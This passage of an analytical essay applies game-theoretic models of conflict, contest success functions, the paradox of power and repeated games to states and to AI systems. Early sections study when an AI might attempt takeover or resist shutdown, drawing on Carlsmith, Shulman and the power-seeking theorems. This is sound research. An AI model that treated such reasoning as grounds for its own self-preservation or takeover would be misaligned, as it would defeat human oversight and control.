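The AI has the same modest goal in every row. An observer who saw it attempt a takeover with a one-in-five chance of success might infer an unlimited demand for power, when the cause was a 10% risk of shutdown. The AI's choice also depends on its patience. At γ = 0.9 and h = 1%, even a free and certain takeover is worth only 9r, slightly less than the 9.2r from cooperation, so the AI leaves the humans in charge.

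Political scientists have debated for decades whether insecurity gives states an unlimited demand for power. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that it does, a position he calls offensive realism. He assumes that states live under anarchy, that every great power can do the others some harm, that no state can be sure of another's intentions, and that states want to survive and act rationally. A state cannot know how much power will keep it safe in ten or twenty years, so its best protection is to be too strong for anyone to threaten. Mearsheimer does see a practical limit, because oceans make it nearly impossible to conquer the whole world. The most a state can realistically hope for is to dominate its own region and stop others from dominating theirs. A sensible state also waits when expanding would do it more harm than good.

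Defensive realists start from similar assumptions but give the opposite advice. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states care first about keeping their position, and Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) studies great powers that expanded until they had made themselves less safe. Defensive realists argue that a state that grows too strong frightens other states, which arm and ally against it, as they did against Napoleonic France, Germany in both world wars and imperial Japan.

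Mearsheimer replies that aggression often benefits the aggressor. He cites a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, or 62%. But the threshold for a bid for dominance is a minimum chance of becoming dominant, and winning one war is rarely enough for that. By Mearsheimer's own account, the United States is the only modern state to have dominated its region, and the four bids just mentioned failed. That is one success in five, which is too few cases for a reliable estimate. If the chance were 20%, a proportional agent with a tenth of all resources would make the bid, but a √x agent with the same share would not.

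In terms of the formula, offensive realists argue that insecurity lowers P, and defensive realists argue that a bid for dominance lowers its own p. Both can be right. The agent with payoffs of x/(x + 0.01) has a 92% threshold, which falls to 46% if it expects only an even chance of surviving in peace. A 60% chance of success would then justify a bid, but not if the bid would bring so many others into the war that the chance drops to 30%. The dispute is therefore over which effect is larger, and that can vary by period or region.

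A state that seeks more power may still stop short of destroying its rivals. One reason, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in discussing AI, is that it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. A self-interested agent gives their welfare no weight, so only losses and risks to itself can stop it.

### Payoffs that depend on rank

The third route applies when an agent cares about having more than others. Some agents enjoy being ahead for its own sake, but a self-interested agent can also care about rank if the prize goes to whoever comes first. For example, a firm may need the largest network to win a market, and a candidate needs more votes than anyone else to win an election.

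Suppose a prize goes to whichever of two agents has more soldiers. If the rival has 60, the agent wants 61 and has no use for a 62nd. The agent's demand therefore has a limit while the rival's army stays the same size. It becomes unlimited only if the rival keeps recruiting, because the agent always needs one more soldier than the rival has. An analyst who studies one agent at a time will underestimate this route to unlimited demand.

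A preference for being ahead is different, and it shows up when fighting has costs. A dominator counts a lead over another agent as a gain. With α = −1, a dominator who has m₁ while a single rival has m₂ gets a utility of 2m₁ − m₂. If it has 10% of all resources and the rival has 90%, peace is worth −0.7, victory 2 and defeat −1, so its threshold for fighting is a 0.3/3 = 10% chance of winning. The self-interested agent with proportional payoffs has the same threshold, so without fighting costs, their willingness to fight doesn't distinguish them.

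Now suppose war destroys half of everything. The self-interested agent's threshold rises to 20%. For the dominator, victory is now worth 1 and defeat −0.5, so even defeat is better than peace, which is worth −0.7. It would go to war with no chance of winning, because its rival would lose more than it would. Greater destruction makes a self-interested agent more cautious but can make a malicious one more willing to fight, so deterrence based on the horrors of war depends on the agent being self-interested.

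### A lower chance of success also weakens the motive

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give an advanced AI reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, accepts this for very powerful AIs but argues that the danger shrinks quickly for AIs that could defeat humanity only with luck. An attempt by such an AI is less likely to succeed, and the AI is also less likely to try, since cooperation becomes the better choice.

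Lowering the chance of success reduces both the number of AIs that try to gain power and the share of those that succeed, and the two effects multiply. Imagine 1,000 AIs, each with a threshold, the lowest chance of success at which it will try. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If each AI has a 90% chance of success, 900 will try and 810 will succeed. At 50%, 500 will try and 250 will succeed. At 10%, 100 will try and only 10 will succeed, a tenth of the number that would succeed if all 1,000 tried regardless of their chances. The even spread is only for illustration. If most AIs had thresholds below 10%, lowering the chance of success to 10% would deter few of them.

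Shulman also suggests that developers could raise the threshold by building AIs whose wants can be satisfied with few resources, or by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives a more detailed comparison between the AI's favourite takeover plan and its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. The choice depends on five factors, which closely match the terms of the formula. The AI's satisfaction with the benign alternative is P. Its ambition, or how much it values the world it would control after a takeover, raises V. Its inhibitions, or its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, lower V. The other two factors are the chance of success, p, and the AI's aversion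 to a failed attempt, which lowers D.

Ambition has to refer to the takeover that is available. Someone might gladly agree to rule a flourishing kingdom but have no wish to rule it after the nuclear war needed to conquer it. Satisfaction has to include everything the agent cares about. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the week with family and also to make one paperclip. Conquering the world would let this person check repeatedly that the paperclip exists, but would mean leaving the family for a month.

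Carlsmith also considers an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to be surer that it has succeeded. Suppose the AI cares only about the paperclip, is already 99.9% sure it has made one, and would lose it if a takeover failed. With V = 1, P = 0.999 and D = 0, a takeover would need a better than 99.9% chance of success to be worth attempting, so even this AI has little reason to try.

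Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument for expecting AI takeover, which he associates with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends heavily on the assumption that takeover will be very easy and possible in many ways. If success is certain, D no longer matters, and any V above P favors takeover, however small the difference. If there are many routes, the AI can probably find one that avoids its inhibitions. Without that assumption, the analyst has to estimate all five factors.

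The most useful disagreement among readers of Carlsmith's post was about P, the value an AI places on its best peaceful option. One reader argued that an AI could lawfully earn money and buy a huge number of paperclips, so war would have to beat a very good alternative. Another expected P to be close to zero, because AIs' goals would barely overlap with what humans would let them do. If peace is hardly better than defeat, the threshold for fighting is also close to zero, so even a weak AI may fight.

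### What the power-seeking theorems establish

So far, each agent's goal has been known. Turner and colleagues study the case where it is unknown. Their measure, POWER, averages over possible goals, but their main theorems are about which choices are optimal for most of those goals.

The theorem compares two actions, a and b, in a Markov decision process. Each opens up a set of possible futures, where a future is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The theorem requires two conditions. First, there must be a way to swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every future available after b becomes one available after a. Second, no other action can lead to the states that follow a and b. If both conditions hold, the rewards of any reward function can be reassigned among the states in at least as many ways that make only a optimal as ways that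 make only b optimal.

This holds for any discount factor, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply. A second theorem has weaker conditions and applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It compares the sets of places where an agent can end up, and agents tend to end up in the larger set. Both theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in and plays perfectly.

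Suppose an agent can go left, where its operators shut it down, or right, where it can settle in any of three places. There are 24 ways to assign long-run rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so the agent avoids it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. Most reward functions favour staying alive, because dying leads to a single "game over" screen while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible.

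From this they conjecture, without proof, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They write that they do not yet understand formally if, when or why seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

The theorem counts the goals for which the larger set of options is better, but whether a bid for dominance is worthwhile also depends on how much better. Suppose an agent can settle in any of 10 states, a successful bid would give it a choice of 1,000 in all, and a failed one would leave it in a single dead end. If the reward of each state is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the best of 10 is worth 0.909 on average, the best of 1,000 is worth 0.999 and the dead end is worth 0.5. An agent that had to decide before learning its goal would need at least an 82% chance of success to justify the bid. If instead each state has a one in 1,000 chance of being worth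 1 and is otherwise worth 0, the agent would need only a 1.4% chance. More options are better in both cases, but only in the second would the agent make a bid that was likely to fail.

### From most goals to unlimited power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the step from such theorems to human disempowerment is much larger than it looks. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Fears of an AI catastrophe depend on the third claim, while most arguments support only the first. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and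 the rule of law.

A self-interested agent has no such scruples, so that example is much weaker for the agents studied here. The distinction still holds, because a useful thing may not be worth what the agent must give up to get it. Thorstad's three objections to the theorem itself do not depend on scruples either.

His first objection is that Turner and colleagues show at most that agents will resist shutdown. Resistance makes an AI that already wants to conquer others harder to stop, but it does not explain why the AI would want to do so. In Saklakov's model, the AI has a reason, but only because it has no other way to be safe. An AI that could protect itself by making a backup copy, or by being useful, would have less need to take control.

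The second objection concerns how the analyst counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with three places to settle, replacing shutdown with seven Dreamland states would send the agent to Dreamland in 70% of cases. Either this is an easy way to make AIs harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the seven states are much the same and value them alike. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

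Third, Thorstad objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had the two numbers swapped, but that does not mean this nearly happened. Upbringing and learning make some values far more likely than others, and training does the same for AIs. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem cannot show who is right about actual training, because its model does not include training.

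Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly chosen desires, and finds that rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. The first bias counts both for and against seeking dominance, because a ruler leaves less to chance than a subject does, but a bid for power with a 50% chance of success leaves a great deal to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but doubts that disempowering humans would serve it, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and invited critics to say how they would assign probabilities to an agent's possible desires.

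Tarsney gives an example of how the spread of preferences among agents can affect which option offers more power. There are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at 8.3% each. An easily pleased agent, who values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second. An agent who is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Nobody can say which option gives more of the power that agents tend to want without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

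Suppose one situation lets an agent produce every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and also lets it shift each of those distributions slightly in any direction. Tarsney proves that any agent that prefers some outcomes to others, whatever its goal, will then accept at least a small risk to get into the first situation. He admits that real choices are seldom like this, because most gains in power close off some other option.

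The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. It gives every agent the best result by its own standards, so V is at its maximum whatever the goal. Near-absolute power comes close to this, so the usefulness of power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining that much. Even then, Tarsney notes, an agent may not try if its prospects are already very good or the attempt has very large downsides. And when there are many strong agents and each can hope for at most a somewhat larger share of power, we may learn little about what they will do from knowing that power is useful.

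An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without controlling others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another proposed. Each has absolute power over the order, and none has a reason to take it from the rest. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one of them can be sure of getting the pizza she wants only if the others cannot block it.

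## Finding the equilibrium between two rivals

So far, the analyst has supplied an agent's chance of success as a number. With two rivals, that chance depends on both sides' efforts, because each can raise its own chance by putting more into the fight and the other can respond by doing the same. To find the equilibrium, the analyst needs a formula for each side's chance of winning given both sides' efforts.

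### Turning effort into a chance of winning

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. The inputs may be soldiers and weapons, but they may also be lawyers or lobbyists, who try to persuade whoever makes the decision. A contest success function turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. The most common one is the ratio form. If side 1 puts in effort G₁ and side 2 puts in G₂, side 1 wins with probability

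p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. A side with twice its rival's effort wins 59% of the time at m = 0.5, 67% at m = 1 and 80% at m = 2. For a risk-neutral agent, p₁ can equally represent side 1's share of the prize.

The other well-known formula is the difference form:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(G₁ − G₂)))

Here k plays the same role as m, and each side's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two efforts. The table shows side 1's chance of winning under each formula.

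| Side 1's effort against side 2's | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 3 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 50 | 67% | 89% | 88% |
| 1,050 against 1,000 | 51% | 54% | 88% |
| 50 against 0 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The last row matters most for choosing between the two formulas. Under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to a rival that makes any at all. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the ratio form fits fighting under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. The difference form fits better where the loser can hide or retreat, where information is poor, or where the winner gets tired or distracted. A country that surrenders without fighting may still keep something, since the victor has to find and extract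 the spoils.

An analyst can also choose between the forms by considering how luck affects the contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that the ratio form follows if chance multiplies each side's effort, and the difference form if chance adds to or subtracts from it, given suitable assumptions about how the luck is distributed. A high m then means that luck plays a small part. They knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas, so an analyst should try several values of m and check whether the conclusion holds.

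### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each bears the cost of its effort whether it wins or loses. Side 1's expected payoff is p₁V − G₁. It should keep adding effort as long as one more unit raises p₁V by more than the 1 it costs. Under the ratio form, one more unit raises p₁ by m·p₁·p₂/G₁, so side 1 stops where

m·p₁·p₂·V / G₁ = 1

Side 2's condition is the same with G₂ in place of G₁. Both conditions can hold only if the efforts are equal. Each side then has an even chance, and the condition becomes

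G₁ = G₂ = mV/4

With V = 100 and m = 1, each side spends 25, wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize. Neither can do better by changing only its own effort. If one side cuts its effort to 20 while the other stays at 25, its payoff falls to 24.4, and if it raises its effort to 30, its payoff falls to 24.5.

Each side's best response to the other's effort shows how the two reach the equilibrium. At m = 1, the best response to a rival's effort G₂ is √(V·G₂) − G₂. If the rival spends only 4, the best response is 16. The rival's best response to 16 is 24, and the best response to 24 is almost exactly 25. Against a rival that spends much more than 25, the best response falls again, to 16 against 64 and to nothing against 100. A large enough force therefore discourages resistance, but here the side that spends 64 is left with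 only 80 − 64 = 16.

If neither side spent anything and they shared the prize, each would have 50. Hirshleifer pointed out that this can never be an equilibrium under the ratio form, because when one side spends nothing, the other can win the whole prize with the smallest effort. The two sides are in the same position as the neighbours in the prisoner's dilemma, except that they also choose how much to fight.

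Higher decisiveness increases the waste. At m = 2, each side spends 50 to win an average of 50, so the contest consumes the entire prize. Above m = 2, each side following the formula would spend more than it can expect to win, and would do better to stay out. But if one side stays out, the other can win with almost no effort, and the first would then gain by competing again. No pair of fixed efforts is therefore an equilibrium, and the sides have to randomise. Modellers usually avoid this by assuming that m is at most 1.

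Rivals are rarely equal. Each unit of side 1's effort might count for as much as four of side 2's, perhaps because side 1 holds the high ground. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, solves this case for m = 1. If each unit of side 1's effort counts for λ of side 2's, both sides still spend the same amount, λV/(1 + λ)², or 16 each when λ is 4 and V is 100. Side 1 wins 80% of the time, and the payoffs are 64 for side 1 and 4 for side 2. A lopsided contest wastes less than an even one, with total spending here of 32 instead of 50.

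The difference form allows two outcomes that the ratio form rules out. One is peace, in which neither side arms. When neither side has made any effort, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by k/4, so its expected gain from a prize of value V is kV/4. If that gain is no more than 1, the effort isn't worth making. In Hirshleifer's example k is 0.04 and V is 100, so kV/4 is exactly 1, and two unarmed sides that split the prize have no reason to arm. If the prize doubles to 200, kV/4 rises to 2 and each side has a reason to arm.

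One side may also give up. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, again with k = 0.04. The side that values it more spends about 66 and the other spends nothing. They receive 93% and 7% of the prize, for payoffs of 307 and 6.7. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the two sides would spend 64 and 16, for payoffs of 256 and 4. Both are better off when one side can spend nothing and still receive part of the prize.

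### Producing or arming

Assuming a fixed prize makes sense for a fight over an oil field or a government contract, but often the rivals also produce what they fight over. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer compares this to a race that a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the opponent, where any effort put into tripping is unavailable for running.

In the model, side 1 has resources R₁ and side 2 has R₂. Each side splits its resources between arms, G, and production, which turns each unit of resources into one unit of output. All output goes into a common pool, B = R₁ + R₂ − G₁ − G₂, which the sides divide according to the ratio form. Side 1's share is p₁, so its payoff is p₁B.

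One more unit of arms now has no separate price. It costs side 1 its share of the unit that nobody produced. Side 1 stops arming where the proportional gain in its share equals the proportional loss in the pool:

m·p₂ / G₁ = 1 / B

which means G₁ = m·p₂·B, and likewise G₂ = m·p₁·B. If side 1 had more arms than side 2, p₁ would exceed p₂, and these equations would require side 1 to have fewer. The two sides must therefore arm equally. With equal resources R, each puts the fraction m/(1 + m) of them into arms and receives R/(1 + m). At m = 1, two sides with 50 units each arm 25, produce 25 and keep 25. Without the threat from the other, each would have kept 50.

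### The paradox of power

The argument for equal arms does not require equal resources. If side 1 has 70 units of resources, side 2 has 30, and m = 1, each side still puts 25 into arms. The richer side then produces 45 and the poorer side 5, so the pool is 50 and each receives 25.

The poorer side's share has risen from 30% to 50%, because it puts 83% of its resources into arms while the richer side puts in only 36%. Hirshleifer (1991) named this result in *The Paradox of Power* and attributed it to the poorer side's stronger motive to fight, since it has little output of its own to protect and much of the richer side's to gain. He used the same reasoning to explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

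The poorer side gets a larger share of the pool but ends with 25, less than the 30 it could have produced in safety, while the richer side falls from 70 to 25. An even poorer rival can gain from the contest. If the resources are 84 and 16, the poorer side would like to spend 25 on arms but has only 16, so it spends everything on arms and produces nothing. The richer side's best response is to spend 24 on arms and produce 60. The poorer side then takes 16/40 of the pool, or 24, which is 50% more than it started with. All of that comes from the richer side's production, and the poorer side would choose this even if it did not value conquest for its own sake.

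Low productivity has a similar effect. Suppose both sides have 60 units, but side 1 turns each unit into 4 of output and side 2 turns each into 1. Side 1 gives up four times as much output for each weapon, so at m = 1 it puts only 25 units into weapons while side 2 puts in 50. They produce 150 between them, and side 2 takes two thirds, so side 1 ends up with 50 and side 2 with 100. If both had been safe from attack, side 1 would have had 240 and side 2 would have had 60. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, compares this with the repeated conquest of rich, settled states by poor but warlike peoples from Central Asia. He also warns against taking the result literally, because it does not hold for every way of producing things and many productive states have been powerful.

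The equality of power also depends on the two sides' outputs simply adding together. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) sets out a version of Hirshleifer's model in which each side's work can make the other's more valuable, as happens between close trading partners. With resources of 70 and 30, m = 1 and a moderate degree of this complementarity (an index of 2, where 1 means none), the richer side puts about 27 into arms and the poorer about 19. The poorer side's share is then 42%, which is still more than its 30% of the resources but no longer half. The richer side also tends to be more powerful if the agents are risk-averse.

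### When high decisiveness breaks anarchy

The paradox weakens and finally reverses as m rises. The table follows the rivals with 70 and 30.

| Decisiveness m | Richer side arms | Poorer side arms | Output | Richer side receives | Poorer side receives | Poorer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.2 | 30 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 45% |
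| 4 | 37.6 | 30 | 32.4 | 23.1 | 9.4 | 29% |

The poorer side still has a motive to fight, but once m exceeds 1.5 it no longer has the resources to match the richer side's arms. Each further rise in m makes this shortage of arms matter more, and above about m = 3.8 the poorer side's share falls below the 30% it started with. The richer side then gets relatively richer, as Hirshleifer found happens when conflict is decisive enough.

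Hirshleifer (1995) concluded in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy can last, as a kind of spontaneous order, only under two conditions. Extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns, which requires a low m, and each side's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy gives way to "amorphy", which is disorder without stable holdings, or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

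Suppose each rival in the table needs 20 to survive. At m = 1.5 both receive exactly 20. At m = 2 the poorer side has 16.6 and the richer has 20.3, so only the richer side can survive. To judge whether a rivalry will end in domination, an analyst therefore needs to know what the weaker side has left after arming, as well as its share.

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, watched groups of ten people try to escape anarchy. In each of 30 rounds, players chose to be predators, who lived off the producers, or producers, who also had to decide how much time to spend on defence. With the payoffs used, theory predicts that about three quarters of the players will be predators and that producers will spend about three quarters of their time on defence, which leaves output at roughly 5% of its maximum. The groups came close to this prediction, and in a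 few rounds of one session everyone chose to be a predator, so nothing was produced.

Other groups had an eleventh member, a ruler, who set the level of defence for all producers. If the ruler chooses 80%, predation is no longer profitable and output rises to 20% of the maximum. Almost all of these groups reached this better outcome quickly. The experiment supports Hobbes's case for a common power, but the ruler earned the same as a producer and so had no chance to profit at the producers' expense.

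### Settling under threat

Both sides arm in these models, but they need not fight. Suppose they arm first, then negotiate over the pool, and go to war only if the talks fail. The rivals with 70 and 30 units have each put 25 into arms, which leaves 50 to divide. If war would destroy 40% of the pool, each can expect half of the remaining 30, or 15. Any division that gives each side more than 15 is better for both than war.

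Garfinkel and Skaperdas give two more reasons to settle, which apply even if war destroys nothing. Most people dislike large risks and would rather have somewhat less than 25 for certain than an even chance of 50 or nothing. War can also leave the winner with a poor mix of resources. Suppose two countries with 25 workers each dispute 100 units of land, and output is the square root of land times workers. If one wins all the land, it produces 50 and the loser produces nothing, an average of 25. If they split the land equally, each produces about 35.

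Yet neither side can safely disarm before the talks, because its arms determine what it would get if the talks failed, and therefore what it can demand. If side 2 had armed only 5, the pool would have been 70, but its chance of winning a war would have been one in six. Dividing the pool in line with those chances would have given it 11.7 instead of 25.

How much the rivals arm depends on the rule they expect to use to divide the pool. If they divide it according to their chances of winning, each puts 25 into arms, just as it would if it expected war, because an extra weapon raises its share by the same proportion in either case. Settling this way saves the output that fighting would destroy, but it doesn't reduce the resources that go into arms.

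Suppose instead that each side receives what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves. Arms don't affect how the savings are divided, so an extra weapon gains a side less than under the first rule. With m = 1 and 40% destruction, each side puts 18.75 into arms and receives 31.25. If war would destroy 80%, each puts only about 8 into arms and receives nearly 42. More destructive weapons therefore reduce arming under this rule but have no effect on it under the first. An analyst who knows all the military facts can still get the level of arming wrong by assuming the wrong bargaining rule.

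Rivals sometimes fight even though both would gain from settling, for instance because they disagree about who would win or because a victory now would change who is stronger later.

### The laboratory test

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, studied how 279 people chose between producing and arming in 24 experiments. Each member of a pair divided an endowment between production, which raised the pair's joint income, and arming, which raised that member's own share of it. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, and others met a new one each round. The main question was whether choices would be closer to the Nash equilibrium or to the cooperative solution, which gives the pair the largest income.

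The Nash equilibrium predicted the subjects' choices best by a wide margin, although they tended to deviate from it somewhat toward cooperation. They deviated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, and more in the sixteenth round than on average. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate. In later experiments on a similar game, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found a stronger effect. When the same people met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after much conflict at the start.

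The paradox of power also appeared. In Duffy and Kim's summary of the results, the gap between partners' incomes was smaller than the gap between their endowments under some versions of the contest formula. Subjects also produced less when the formula favoured appropriation. The experiment shows that ordinary people playing for money come to make roughly the predicted choices. It can't show that real conflicts follow the ratio form, because the experimenters built that formula into the game.

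### Errors that change the answer

The easiest mistake is to treat the prize as fixed when fighting shrinks it. If two sides start with 50 units each and the analyst takes the prize to be V = 100, the formula mV/4 gives 25 units of arms per side at m = 1. That happens to be correct, so a check at m = 1 will not reveal the error. At m = 2 the formula gives 50 per side, which would leave nothing, but each side actually arms 33 and keeps 17. At m = 0.5 the formula gives too low a figure, 12.5 instead of 16.7.

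Correcting this can lead to the opposite mistake of subtracting arms twice. Once the pool excludes the resources that went into arms, writing the payoff as p₁B − G₁ subtracts them again. At m = 1, that payoff predicts that each side arms 12.5, half the correct amount.

The solution must also fit each side's budget, because the equations for equal arms can give 25 units of arms for a side that has only 16. In the fixed-prize contest, *Contest Models of War* shows that at m = 1 the paradox starts to weaken when the poorer side has less than a quarter of the prize's value to spend. If both sides have less than that, both spend everything, and their relative power depends on their relative wealth.

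The choice of formula can also determine the conclusion. The ratio form guarantees that two rivals will arm, so a model that uses it is no evidence that disarmament is impossible. To support that claim, an analyst would need to check whether it also holds under the difference form.

Finally, the damage from war may depend on how heavily the two sides have armed. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and Leeson report an experiment in which cooperation was nearly a third higher when destruction depended on the level of arms than when it did not. A model that assumes a constant rate of destruction leaves out this reason for restraint and may predict too much conflict.

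## Adding time to the rivalry

Rivals who will meet again have to consider how today's choice affects later ones. A patient agent has a reason for restraint because its victim can retaliate, but it also has a reason to go to war, since a rival who loses badly enough may never come back.

The discount factor γ measures patience. At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next period is worth 90 today, and a payoff of 1 every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10. γ can also represent the probability that the rivalry lasts another period.

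### Restraint under the threat of retaliation

Take the prisoner's dilemma between two neighbours, in which seizing alone yields 5, mutual restraint 3, mutual seizure 1 and restraining alone 0. Suppose they play it every period, and each restrains until the other seizes, then seizes forever. An agent that keeps to this rule gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). An agent that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Restraint is at least as good when

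γ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = ½

Restraint is worth 30 and seizure 14 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.4 restraint is worth 5 and seizure about 5.7, so the threat no longer deters seizure.

The argument also fails if both agents know which period is the last. Nothing deters seizure in that period, so good behaviour in the period before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A random ending avoids this. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory and used a random rule to decide whether each game continued. A longer expected future significantly reduced opportunism, by close to the amount theory predicts.

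### The folk theorem

The threat of permanent retaliation can support much more than mutual restraint. Call the payoff an agent can secure in each period, even if the other does its worst, its security level. Here it is 1. The folk theorem says that if agents can observe each other's past moves and are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce, and that give every agent more than its security level, are the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (The name comes from the fact that game theorists knew the result before anyone published it.)

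Suppose one neighbour seizes in every second period while the other always restrains, and both will seize forever if either departs from this pattern. The first averages a payoff of 4 per period and the second 1.5. This is an equilibrium at any γ above about 0.84, because neither can then gain by departing. Permanent mutual seizure is also an equilibrium, at any γ. If both agents are patient enough, an agent's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to about 4.3.

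The theorem therefore predicts very little. Peace, war and something close to subjugation are all consistent with it, and greater patience only adds to the possible outcomes. To make a prediction, an analyst has to explain why the agents would settle on one equilibrium rather than another. The agents may also have trouble settling on one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but also gives states a reason to bargain harder, since they will live with the terms for longer.

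The threat of retaliation may also be less credible than it looks. The punisher loses 2 per period by retaliating, so after a breach both neighbours would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and the threat does little to deter an agent that expects forgiveness. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) note in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* that many equilibria with restraint have this weakness, while the simple strategies that lead to conflict do not.

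### When patience favours war

McBride and Skaperdas study rivalries in which the loser of a war drops out for good and so cannot retaliate. A worked example shows how this reverses the effect of patience.

Two equal rivals dispute a prize of 100 per period. Each has to spend 20 on arms in every period to keep its bargaining position. If they settle, each gets 50 and keeps 30 after paying for arms. If they fight, war cuts the first period's prize to 40. Each has an even chance of winning it, so each expects 20, which only covers its arms. From then on the winner takes 100 per period and needs no arms, which is worth 50 per period to each side before it knows who will win. The two courses are worth

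settlement: 30 / (1 − γ)

war: 50γ / (1 − γ)

War pays when γ exceeds 0.6.

| Discount factor | Settle and stay armed | Fight now | Both disarm for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 75 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 450 | 500 |

War works like an investment here. It destroys 60 once and saves the 40 that the two sides would otherwise spend on arms in every later period. In general, McBride and Skaperdas find that war pays when γ exceeds

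destruction / (destruction + total arming per period)

which is 60/(60 + 40) in this case. The threshold does not depend on who is likely to win. Above it, armed peace wastes more than war, so no way of dividing the prize can leave both sides better off than fighting. Settling within a single period saves what war would destroy, but it leaves the cost of all future arming in place.

Both agents would do better still if they disarmed, as the last column shows, but the threat of retaliation cannot keep them disarmed. Suppose both have disarmed and one secretly acquires just enough weapons to be sure of winning. The victim cannot retaliate afterwards, so at γ = 0.9 the attack is worth 40 + 900 = 940, compared with 500 from keeping the peace. Disarmament would be safe from such an attack only if γ were below about 0.17, meaning the agents cared very little about the future.

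The result depends heavily on how long victory lasts. If the loser recovers after the winner has had one period alone, war is never worthwhile, however patient the rivals are. If recovery takes one more period, war is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.82. An analyst therefore needs to know how quickly a defeated rival could rebuild before concluding that patience favors peace or war.

Agents are also less willing to fight when war does lasting damage. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model, war permanently shrinks the prize. If the agents value both periods equally and decisiveness m is 1, they fight when war would destroy less than 20% of the prize. If they value the second period half as much as the first, the limit falls to about 14%. Lower decisiveness also makes them less willing to fight, because rivals then arm less in peacetime and would save less by eliminating each other.

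### Patience in the laboratory

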